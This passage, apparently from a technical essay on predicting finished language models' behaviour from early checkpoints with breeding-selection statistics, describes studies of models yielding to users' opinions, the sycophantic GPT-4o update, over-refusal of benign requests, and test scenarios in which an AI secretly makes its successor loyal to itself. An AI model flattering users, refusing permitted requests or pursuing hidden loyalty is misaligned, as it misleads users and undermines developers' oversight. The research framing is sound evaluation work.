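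The neutral remark is needed because models often abandon a planted answer without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict after a neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai therefore measure yielding as the probability of a change after an opposing opinion minus the probability after the neutral remark. A change counts even if it corrects a wrong verdict.

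In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the average amount of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction-style data entered the mix. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training increased yielding in some lineages and decreased it in others, with a median change of 0.11.

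The researchers also tested some models on 240 true or false factual claims. The results give a rough idea of how well the base model's average carries over.

| Base model | Yielding in the base | Yielding in models trained from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.12, 0.22, 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.09, 0.13, 0.16 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.35 | 0.29, 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.50, 0.68 |

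Both Olmo bases yielded more than both Llama bases, and every model trained from an Olmo base ended higher than every model trained from a Llama base. Within the Llama family, the smaller base yielded less than the larger one, but two of its three descendants ended higher than all of the larger base's descendants. Four bases from two families is a very small sample, and the clearest difference is between the families, so a developer comparing bases from one family can't rely on that difference.

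### Which questions a model yields on

Two models with the same average can change their verdicts on quite different questions. Hermes 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. On the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

To find out when this pattern forms, Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicts the released model's. Two checkpoints could look alike just because both change their verdicts on the same questions even without pressure, so Huang and Cai removed that similarity first.

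1. Predict how much the released model yields on each question, using only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. Add up the squared errors on questions left out of the fitting, and call the total *E*₀.
2. Add one more predictor, how much the earlier checkpoint itself yields on each question. Call the new total *E*₁.
3. The share of the remaining error that this removes is 1 − *E*₁/*E*₀.

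If the errors fall from 100 to 15, the share is 0.85. A share of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding does not improve the predictions, and a negative share means it makes them worse. The share is a squared quantity, so 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.39 and 0.85 to roughly 0.92.

The next table gives the range across six released models trained with SFT and DPO. Four are from Olmo 3 and two are from Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. A "sibling" is a model with the same base but different post-training.

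| Earlier checkpoint | Stated opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.01 to 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Best sibling | 0.11 to 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| The model's own SFT checkpoint | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.95 |

The base model's pattern of yielding is therefore almost no help in predicting the final pattern, although on factual claims its share reached 0.30 in one case. The base model can still help in another way, because on three of the routes, pretraining checkpoints' answers without pressure sometimes explained 30 to 45 percent of the variation in the final pattern. The shares in the table count only what yielding adds to that.

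The figures for DPO are high partly because the reinforcement learning that follows it barely changes the pattern in most of these lineages. In Olmo 2 32B, however, most of the final pattern formed during reinforcement learning.

Models that skip SFT are another exception. Huang and Cai tested five versions of Olmo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base. With all 13 kinds of pressure combined, the base's pattern removed 94 percent of the remaining error for the version trained on maths, 91 percent for code and 33 percent for instruction following. For the two versions of the same base that went through SFT, the figures were 9 and 4 percent. The result depends on the prompt format. With the models' own chat format instead of plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, the five figures ranged from 5 to 76 percent.

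These shares measure agreement across questions between two models, not correlation across candidates, so a developer can't put them into the formula for the gain from selection. They do show which checkpoint to use when looking for a model's weak spots. For Tülu 3 70B, the researchers listed the 48 questions out of 240 on which the released model yielded most. A list of the same length from its DPO checkpoint shared 90 percent of its questions with that list, and one from a sibling shared 50 percent. Random choice would give 20 percent.

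A developer who tests new candidates only on questions that an earlier release got wrong may therefore miss many of the new weaknesses, even if both models share a base. All this evidence comes from short exchanges with two possible answers, and the published intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

### Toxic data and a less toxic model

The clearest candidate for a negative correlation in an alignment trait comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between zero and 25 percent of the total. They trained two seeds of each mixture and used an automatic classifier to rate the models' completions of 3,000 prompts from each of two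 test sets on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the base models, more toxic data meant more toxic output, at least up to 20 percent toxic data, but later training reversed the order. With 10 percent toxic data, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on the ToxiGen prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Toxic share of pretraining | ToxiGen after SFT | ToxiGen after DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts after DPO |
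|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Of the five base models, the one from the clean mixture was the least toxic, but it became the most toxic after both SFT and DPO. A developer who chose a base model by its toxicity score would therefore have picked the worst starting point. On ToxiGen, the rank correlation between toxicity before and after DPO is −0.7.

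Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal activity. They trained tiny networks on 12 artificial patterns with only four dimensions available. When one group of patterns was rare in the data, its directions overlapped more with those of other patterns, and adding examples reduced the overlap. If the same holds for toxicity, a model that has seen little toxic text has no separate direction for it, and suppressing it also disturbs other concepts. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers that read the internal activity recognised toxic text better after pretraining with 25 percent toxic data, by about one percentage point on average.

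The researchers also tried *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the model with 10 percent toxic data, and it reduced general language ability by nearly the same amount in both. Strong steering lowered the scores to 19.8 and 2.6, but it damaged the second model's language ability more, so that comparison is less fair. Steering does not change the weights, so the SFT and DPO results are more relevant to choosing checkpoints.

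The gaps after DPO are large, up to 12 points on one test and 17 on the other, but the gaps after SFT are only about two points on each test and may be noise. The results may not generalise, because the models were small and had little pretraining. The mixtures with more toxic data also had more data in total, which could account for some of the difference. The effect levels off, and beyond about 15 percent toxic data the final model gets more toxic again, so the correlation would probably be positive among mixtures with a lot of toxic data.

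Most importantly, these candidates differed only in how much toxic text they had seen. Ordinary candidates also differ in ways that could make a model less toxic at every stage, which would push the correlation up. The experiment shows that a negative correlation is possible, but a developer can't use it to determine the correlation among a particular set of candidates.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

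The effects mostly persisted in another pretraining experiment, with one possible reversal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model saw the ordinary text, and another saw text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

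Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The next table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action. The researchers based the synthetic documents on the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | First set | Held-out set |
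|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, and the best base model was still the best afterward by a wide margin. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the first set, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

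The model trained on text about misaligned AI started 6 points above the ordinary one but ended below it. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. But each model had only one training run, and these two base models had tied on the held-out questions. The evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence that the 36-point lead persisted.

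Adding the aligned stories only in the last 1 percent of base training changed the base model's answers more than adding them throughout. After post-training, however, the model trained on them throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices (13.2 percent against 15.2), though a two-point gap between single runs could easily be chance.

Persistence may have been easy here because nothing in the later stages counteracted it. The safety examples in SFT and DPO were mainly about harmful user requests, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. There was also no reinforcement learning.

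### Opinions set during fine-tuning

Whether a later stage's training favors changing a trait also matters for a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions about contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

SFT quickly set a stance that depended on the training data. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on the synthetic dataset Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of support by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those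 in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets then changed little, but some of the shifts they measured were not negligible. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 0.20 with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Both increases are smaller than the largest SFT effect.

The researchers think the stances mostly persisted because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets rarely differ in stance, so they provide little signal for changing it. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting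 model.

A shift of this kind doesn't necessarily invalidate an early comparison, because the next stage can change the order of candidates only if it moves them by different amounts. DPO shifted the model more fully towards a stance it already favoured than towards one it didn't, which would tend to preserve the order of candidates or even widen the gaps between them. But the correlation between a stance after SFT and the final stance depends on the preference data, so a developer who changes that data has to measure the correlation again.

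### Dividing the variance between stages

All of these experiments varied one stage and held the others fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the data at two stages to compare directly how each influenced 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for every combination.

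Each bias score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to one designed to trigger the bias, and runs from −1 to 1. These are the averages over seeds for two of the biases. The first is a tendency to judge valid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
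| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias follows the base model, so a developer could learn a lot about it from that model, but almost nothing about loss aversion, which follows the fine-tuning data. These are two of the most clear-cut of the 32 cases, though, and the researchers included belief bias because the released versions of the two models differed on it.

Across all the biases combined, models that shared a base model were more alike than models that shared fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other teams had fully fine-tuned.

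The published scores for individual seeds also allow an estimate of how much each stage contributes. The standard calculation for a two-by-two design splits the total variance into four parts, after allowing for the differences expected from noise alone.

| Source of variance | Approximate share, all 32 biases |
|---|---|
| Base model | 12% |
| Fine-tuning data | 6% |
| Particular combination of the two | 4% |
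| Seeds and test noise | 78% |

The base model accounts for about 12 percent of the variance, roughly twice the share of the fine-tuning data, but most of the variance comes from neither. Even a perfect measurement of the base model could therefore have a correlation of only about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12) with the score of a single finished model. For belief bias on valid arguments, where the base model accounts for roughly 80 percent of the variance, the limit would be about 0.9.

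The shares also depend on which models the experiment includes. OLMo and T5 have different architectures and pretraining data, so they differ far more than two checkpoints from one developer would, which inflates the base model's share. The researchers also fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, which may limit how much the second stage can change the model.

A developer can use the same design with any trait by training several bases on several versions of the next stage, with at least two seeds each, much as in the replicated trial for estimating a correlation. If the combination of base and next stage accounts for a large share of the variation, the best base for one fine-tuning dataset may not be the best for another, and the developer can't use an early score to rank the bases until they have chosen the data.

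### A release candidate that passed its tests

All of this assumes that the developer measures the trait. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

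OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the candidate was approved for release. Its scores on the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague impression.

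The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the trial judged the candidate partly by the same kind of rating. If users like being agreed with, a more sycophantic candidate will do better in such a trial. The training signal and the selection test then have the same bias, so adding more users to the trial would only have increased confidence in the wrong result.

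OpenAI also reports that several changes each looked beneficial when tested alone but together may have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A large share for combinations in the swapped design indicates the same difficulty, that separate tests of the parts don't predict how the whole will behave. This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no sycophancy scores for the candidate, so outsiders can't tell how easily a test would have caught the problem. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

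## Combining several early scores into one index

OpenAI had good evaluation results, a favourable user trial and a few uneasy testers, but no fixed rule for weighing them. Breeders have had such a rule since 1936, when Smith published a method for selecting plants on several traits at once. Hazel adapted it to livestock a few years later. The *Smith–Hazel index* is a weighted sum of scores whose weights are chosen to make it correlate as highly as possible with what the breeder wants.

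### Deriving the weights

The calculation needs three sets of numbers. **P** contains the variances and covariances of the early scores as measured, including noise. **G** contains the covariance of each early score with each final trait. **a** contains the value the developer places on one unit of each final trait. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) derives the weights by treating the index as a prediction of the target.

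1. Express each score *x* as a difference from the candidates' average. The index is *I* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and the target *H* is the sum of the final traits, each multiplied by its value in **a**.
2. The average squared difference between *I* and *H* is **b**′**Pb** − 2**b**′**Ga** + the variance of *H*.
3. This error is smallest where a small change in any weight leaves it unchanged, which happens when **Pb** = **Ga**.
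4. Solving for the weights gives

**b** = **P**⁻¹**Ga**

Rescaling an index changes its error but not its correlation with the target, so the weights with the smallest error also give the highest correlation. With two scores, whose covariances with the target are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the solution is

*b*₁ = (*c*₁*P*₂₂ − *c*₂*P*₁₂) ÷ (*P*₁₁*P*₂₂ − *P*₁₂²)

and the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped for *b*₂. The expected gain from selection is *i* times the standard deviation of the index.

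Combining several early scores into one index is a multiple regression. van der Werf (2005), in *Genetic change of multiple traits*, points out that a breeder can first predict each final trait from all the scores together, then multiply each prediction by the trait's value and add the results. This separates the predictions, which depend on evidence, from the values, which are a matter of judgement.

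### A useful score with a negative weight

Suppose a developer measures the accuracy and answer diversity of SFT checkpoints, and wants to predict how many points of accuracy each checkpoint will gain during reinforcement learning. The numbers here are invented. The accuracy score has a standard deviation of 4, the diversity score has a standard deviation of 5, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. The gain has a standard deviation of 3 and correlates at 0.2 with accuracy and 0.6 with diversity.

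The variances in **P** are therefore 16 and 25, with a covariance of 10, and the covariances with the target are 2.4 and 9.

*b*₁ = (2.4 × 25 − 9 × 10) ÷ 300 = −0.1

*b*₂ = (9 × 16 − 2.4 × 10) ÷ 300 = 0.4

Accuracy gets a negative weight even though more accurate checkpoints gain more on average. They gain more because they also tend to be more diverse. Among equally diverse checkpoints, each additional point of accuracy goes with a gain that is 0.1 points smaller. The weight would have been zero if accuracy's correlation with the gain had been 0.3 instead of 0.2.

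But the developer probably cares about final accuracy, which is the starting accuracy plus the gain. If three quarters of the variance in the accuracy score reflects real differences between checkpoints and the rest is unrelated noise, the covariances with final accuracy are 14.4 for accuracy and 19 for diversity, and the weights become 0.57 and 0.53. An index built to predict improvement would have ranked checkpoints lower for having high starting accuracy.

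Negative weights of this kind also occur in animal breeding. In one of van der Werf's examples, a breeder predicts an animal's breeding value from its own record and the average record of its full siblings, who share some of its environment. When heritability is above 0.7, the siblings' average gets a negative weight because it then mainly indicates how much of the animal's record came from the shared environment. Similarly, if a grader favours long answers, a developer could give length a negative weight to correct for this bias, even if length correlates positively with real quality.

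### Minimum thresholds

The common alternative to an index, which breeders call *independent culling*, is to set a minimum for each score and reject any candidate that misses one. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*, calculated the expected gains from both methods for a cereal breeding programme with two target traits. The expected gain was 28 percent lower with thresholds than with the Smith–Hazel index when the traits had a genetic correlation of −0.5, and 24 percent lower when it was 0.5. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations of thresholds and kept the best, but they had optimised the rest of the programme for the index.

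Setting a separate threshold for each score works less well than combining the scores into an index, because it doesn't account for how far a candidate is above or below each threshold. A candidate that narrowly misses one minimum is rejected even if its other scores are excellent, while one that barely meets every minimum is kept. For two uncorrelated, perfectly measured traits of equal value, keeping the top half on each leaves a quarter of the candidates, and their total gain is 11 percent lower than if the top quarter had been chosen by the sum of the two traits. Noise makes long lists of thresholds worse, since a good candidate with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 percent chance of passing them all.

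However, an index lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on any other. Van der Werf notes that this fails for a breeding company whose animals fall below the level customers will accept on some trait. It also fails for a model that gives instructions for making a weapon, since no maths score compensates for that. The safety average that ranked K2-V2 first had the same defect, and a limit on how often a model may refuse benign requests would have excluded K2-V2. A developer can set thresholds for the few failures that would rule out release and use an index for everything else.

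### Holding one trait constant

Sometimes a developer wants to improve one trait without changing another. Kempthorne and Nordskog published the *restricted index* for this purpose in 1959. It maximises the correlation with the target on the condition that the index has zero covariance with the restricted trait. One way to calculate it is

restricted weights = ordinary weights − *k* × weights that best predict the restricted trait

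where *k* is the number that brings this covariance to zero.

In this invented example, a developer wants a model to refuse more harmful requests without increasing over-refusal. The two SFT scores again have variances of 16 and 25 and a covariance of 10.

| Early score | Covariance with final refusal of harmful requests | Covariance with final over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 8 | 6 |
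| Over-refusal | 6 | 12 |

The restriction requires 6*b*₁ + 12*b*₂ = 0, so the index is the refusal score minus half the over-refusal score. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints by the refusal score alone would raise final refusal by 3.1 points and over-refusal by 2.3. Choosing by the restricted index would raise refusal by 2.2 points and leave over-refusal at the candidates' average, which may itself be too high.

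*Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials* (Endelman, 2023) describes the same problem in potato breeding. Yield had a genetic correlation of 0.57 with late maturity, so selecting on an index of yield and fry colour would have delayed the harvest. Endelman restricted the weights so that selection would improve the crop without delaying the harvest.

How much a restriction reduces the total gain depends on whether the traits conflict. In calculations by Marulanda and colleagues, the unrestricted index gained 13.5 percent more total value than the restricted one when the two traits were negatively correlated, and 112 percent more when they were positively correlated. In the second case, both traits could have improved together, but the restriction prevented it. A rule that holds over-refusal constant is therefore a mistake if some of a developer's candidates refuse more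 harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa add that each further restriction lowers the correlation between the index and the overall target.

Restricting a trait also implicitly assigns it a value. In the refusal example, *k* is 0.59, so the restricted index is identical to an ordinary one that counts each point of over-refusal as a loss of 0.59 points of refusal. The implied value can be extreme. In van der Werf's cattle example, the breeder wants heavier cattle that eat no more, but weight and feed intake have a genetic correlation of 0.5. Holding feed intake constant cuts the gain in weight from 6.9 kilograms per round to about 4.8. An ordinary index would do this only if an extra kilogram of feed per day cost as much as nine kilograms of body weight were worth, and van der Werf considers anything above one kilogram too high.

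### When the weights are wrong

We have so far assumed that the covariances are known exactly, but in practice they are always estimates. *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) says a breeder needs the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of every trait, plus the observed and genetic correlations between every pair. That makes 8 numbers for two traits and 120 for ten.

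*Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices* (Sales and Hill, 1976), a paper in two parts, calculates how much efficiency an index loses through errors in these numbers. The first part covers an index that combines an animal's own record with its relatives' records of the same trait. The loss was very small even when the estimates were far off, and data from about 20 families were often enough to keep it below 1 percent. This resembles averaging several runs of one test, where such errors do little harm.

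Adding a different trait is riskier. In the second part, Sales and Hill found that breeders will usually overestimate the benefit. If the second trait adds nothing, the index appears to improve but actually gets worse by the same amount. They put the loss at roughly a quarter of the squared *coefficient of variation* (the standard error divided by the estimate) of the main trait's heritability. With a heritability of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.2, the loss is about 6 percent.

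Van der Werf reproduces their figures for how much data a second trait needs before including it helps on average. For a main trait with a heritability of 0.2, a second trait that could raise the gain by 39 percent needed records on 208 animals in families of four. One that could raise it by 5 percent needed about 1,700, and one that could raise it by half a percent needed 17,800. So a developer with few finished runs should add a score only if it is likely to make a large difference.

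The invented accuracy and diversity scores show the same thing. The next table gives each selection method's correlation with the target. The last row is a rough calculation for weights estimated by regression, assuming the final results have no noise.

| Selection on | Points gained during RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT accuracy alone | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Diversity alone | 0.60 | 0.75 |
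| Simple sum of the two scores | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Best possible weights | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Weights estimated from 12 finished candidates | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Both scores help predict final accuracy, and combining them improves the prediction whichever method the developer uses. The simple sum works as well as the best weights and requires no estimates. For predicting the gain during reinforcement learning, accuracy adds almost nothing to diversity. Its best weight is −0.1, but an estimate from 12 candidates has a standard error of about 0.24, too large to determine even the sign reliably. Using diversity alone works better in this case, provided the developer already knows it is the better score. An index with estimated weights would need around 50 finished candidates to match it.

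Marulanda and colleagues also tested a *base index*, which uses the values in **a** directly as weights and ignores the covariances. It gained almost as much as the Smith–Hazel index in every scenario, and they recommend it for practical breeding. A developer can use this index only when each early score measures an early version of a final trait, as refusal after SFT does for final refusal. It provides no weight for a score like answer diversity, which matters only as a predictor. It would also give full weight to an early score that later training makes irrelevant.

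### Two predictors of success in reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues ran a small test of combining scores in their maths experiments. For the models trained on different amounts of data, they predicted the final score once from held-out loss and once from pass@64, then averaged the two predictions. They fitted each predictor on half of the models, tested it on the other half, and measured its accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in final scores that a prediction accounts for.

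| Model | Measure | Held-out loss | Pass@64 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Rank correlation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama | *R*² | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mistral | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mistral | *R*² | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Averaging the two predictors helped with Llama, where they were equally good and their errors apparently partly cancelled. With Mistral, pass@64 was the less accurate predictor of the final scores, and the average did worse than held-out loss alone, as one would expect when unequal predictors get equal weights. But there were only ten Mistral models, so each fit used five, and the published errors on the *R*² values are about 0.25 to 0.3. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence against averaging, and estimating separate weights from five models would probably have worked worse than equal weights.

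Kang and colleagues instead suggest discarding candidates that have both a low SFT score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. This threshold is lenient, since a candidate must do poorly on both measures to be discarded. The procedure needs no weights, but the researchers didn't compare it with the average.

### Who decides what a point of safety is worth

More data can improve **P** and **G**, but not **a**. Marulanda and colleagues say the values in **a** can come from the breeder's experience, the money each trait earns, and the breeder's past choices. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa accept that there is no general method for setting these values, and describe an index that doesn't need them because it finds the combination of traits that the measurements predict best. That index would be a poor substitute for checkpoints, because how predictable a behaviour is has no bearing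 on how much it matters.

Prices can also give unintended results. Marulanda and colleagues took values for wheat from the German market, where high-protein grain earned farmers only 2 euros per 100 kilograms more than the basic price of 17.23 euros. Selecting on the resulting index would raise yield by about 105 kilograms per hectare each year, but protein content would slowly fall. Revenue would be an even worse guide for an AI developer, because the people harmed by a model's answer to a dangerous request are often not its customers. Values inferred from past choices can reproduce the mistakes in those choices. For example, values inferred from OpenAI's approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would give a large weight to users' ratings and almost none to the testers' unease.

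Breeders often need only rough values. Vandepitte and Hazel found that an error of 50 percent in any one value reduced the efficiency of a pig-breeding index by less than 1 percent. Van der Werf warns that this tolerance disappears when improving one trait makes another worse, and refusal is such a case. Suppose that a one-point rise in over-refusal cancels out the benefit of a 0.6-point rise in harmful-request refusal. A developer who gave over-refusal a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6 would, with the best of ten checkpoints, raise harmful-request refusal by 2.9 points and over-refusal by 1.6. One who used 0.9 would raise harmful-request refusal by only 0.9 points and lower over-refusal by 1.8. Each would lose about 11 percent of the possible value, but their models would differ noticeably.

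In practice, a company's team structure may determine the weights. Kang and colleagues note that companies often give SFT and reinforcement learning to separate teams, each of which optimises its own metrics. The SFT team's preferred benchmark then gets all the weight at that stage, even though nobody decided that refusal or honesty is worth nothing. To avoid this, the people responsible for the released model could decide how much each aspect of its final behaviour is worth before they see any candidate's scores. They don't have to agree on a single number. If the same checkpoint ranks first at every value between 0.3 and 0.9, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the top checkpoint changes within that range, they know which judgement the choice depends on.

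## Selecting in several rounds

An index combines scores that are all available at once, but a developer gets scores at different times, and some take far more compute than others. Testing an SFT checkpoint for refusal takes little compute, while finding out how it behaves after reinforcement learning can take days on a large cluster. The obvious plan is to discard some candidates using the first score and run the longer measurement only on the rest. Breeders call this *multi-stage selection*. Cochran worked out the case of two rounds in 1951, and Young extended it to more rounds in 1964.

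### Rounds, shares and costs

The breeder fixes the share of candidates to keep overall, *p*, and then divides the selection between rounds. With two rounds,

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares kept in each round. A developer who wants one checkpoint out of 50 could keep ten and then one of the ten (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), or keep two and then one of the two.

Cost enters because later measurements apply only to the survivors. Xu and Muir (1992), in *Selection index updating*, write the cost per starting candidate as

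cost = *a*₁ + *a*₂*q*₁ + *a*₃*q*₁*q*₂ + …

where each *a* is the price of one round's measurements. In one of their examples, a breeder keeps a fifth of a flock of White Leghorn hens. Weighing a bird at 20 weeks costs 17 cents, measuring the mass of its eggs costs 179 cents, and measuring how much it eats costs 250 cents.

| Scheme | Cost per bird | Gain per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Measure all three traits on every bird | 446 cents | 31.0 cents |
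| Measure weight and egg mass on every bird | 196 cents | 30.9 cents |
| Discard 55% on weight, then measure egg mass | 96 cents | 19.8 cents |

The feed measurement accounts for more than half the cost of the full scheme and adds almost nothing to the gain. The last scheme has the highest gain for each cent spent but gives up more than a third of the gain. Xu and Muir point out that gain per cent spent is the wrong target for a company whose birds other firms multiply many times over, because even a small genetic improvement pays for a lot of measuring. A developer whose model will have millions of users is in much the same position.

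Breeders still plan programmes with Cochran's formula. Marulanda and colleagues used it to divide a budget worth 10,000 field plots between making wheat lines (at the cost of one plot each), reading their DNA (two plots each), producing hybrid seed and running field trials. They searched all possible divisions for each scenario. One round of selection using DNA predictions followed by one round of field trials always gave more gain per year than two rounds of field trials, even when the DNA predictions were poor.

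### What the first round uses up

Selection in the first round leaves less variation among the checkpoints for the second round to select from. Suppose the proxy score and the final value each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is ρ.

1. The developer keeps every candidate above a cutoff *x*, which gives a selection intensity of *i*. Among the survivors, the variance of the proxy falls from 1 to 1 − *k*, where *k* = *i*(*i* − *x*).
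2. The final value equals ρ times the proxy plus a remainder that the proxy doesn't predict. The remainder has a variance of 1 − ρ², and selection on the proxy leaves it alone.
3. The survivors' final values therefore have a variance of ρ²(1 − *k*) + 1 − ρ², which simplifies to 1 − *k*ρ².

Keeping the top fifth gives *i* = 1.40, *x* = 0.84 and *k* = 0.78. At a correlation of 0.7, the variance in final value falls to 0.62 and the standard deviation to 0.79. The best of ten survivors is then about 1.2 above the average of the ten, compared with 1.5 for ten random candidates.

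A noisy final test makes this worse, because selection reduces the real differences between candidates but not the noise. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* therefore recalculates heritability for the second round from the variance that remains. A final test with a repeatability of 0.8 across all candidates has a repeatability of only 0.71 among these survivors, and the second round gains 1.0 instead of 1.2.

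The first round also changes how useful other early scores are. The covariance between any two of them, or between one of them and the final value, falls by *k* times the product of their covariances with the score used for selection. Suppose a developer has two refusal tests, each with a correlation of 0.5 with final refusal, and keeps the top fifth on one of them. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the unused test's correlation with final refusal drops to about 0.30 among the survivors. If the tests are unrelated, it rises to 0.56. So a second cheap test is worth running after the first only if it measures something different. (A developer who estimates these correlations from survivors alone has to correct for the selection.)

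### Fifty candidates, ten finished

In this example, a team keeps the ten of 50 candidates with the best proxy scores, trains all ten to the end, and chooses the best with an error-free final test. The correlations below are between the measured proxy and the true final value, so they already account for the proxy's noise. All other figures are in standard deviations of the final value.

| Correlation | Average of the ten kept | Spread among the ten | Expected value of the one chosen |
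|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.41 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

Finishing all 50 candidates would give a gain of 2.25. At a correlation of 0.7, the early round saves four fifths of the final training and loses almost none of that gain, even though it discards the best candidate about one time in five. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the result is respectable because the final test makes up for a mediocre early choice. Simply taking the top proxy scorer at that correlation would gain only 0.7.

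At a correlation of zero, the early round wastes effort but does no harm, since the ten candidates it keeps are as good as ten picked at random. At −0.3, it is worse than chance. The developer reaches 1.1 by using the proxy, but would have reached 1.5 by finishing ten random candidates. Nothing in the data would look wrong, because the final test does find the best of the ten, and that model is far above the other nine.

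The loss at a correlation of −0.3 is also larger than the benefit at 0.3 (0.47 against 0.36). The average shifts by the same amount in both cases, but the narrower spread among the survivors makes the result worse in both. A developer who thought the two correlations equally likely would therefore do better on average to pick the ten at random.

### How many to keep

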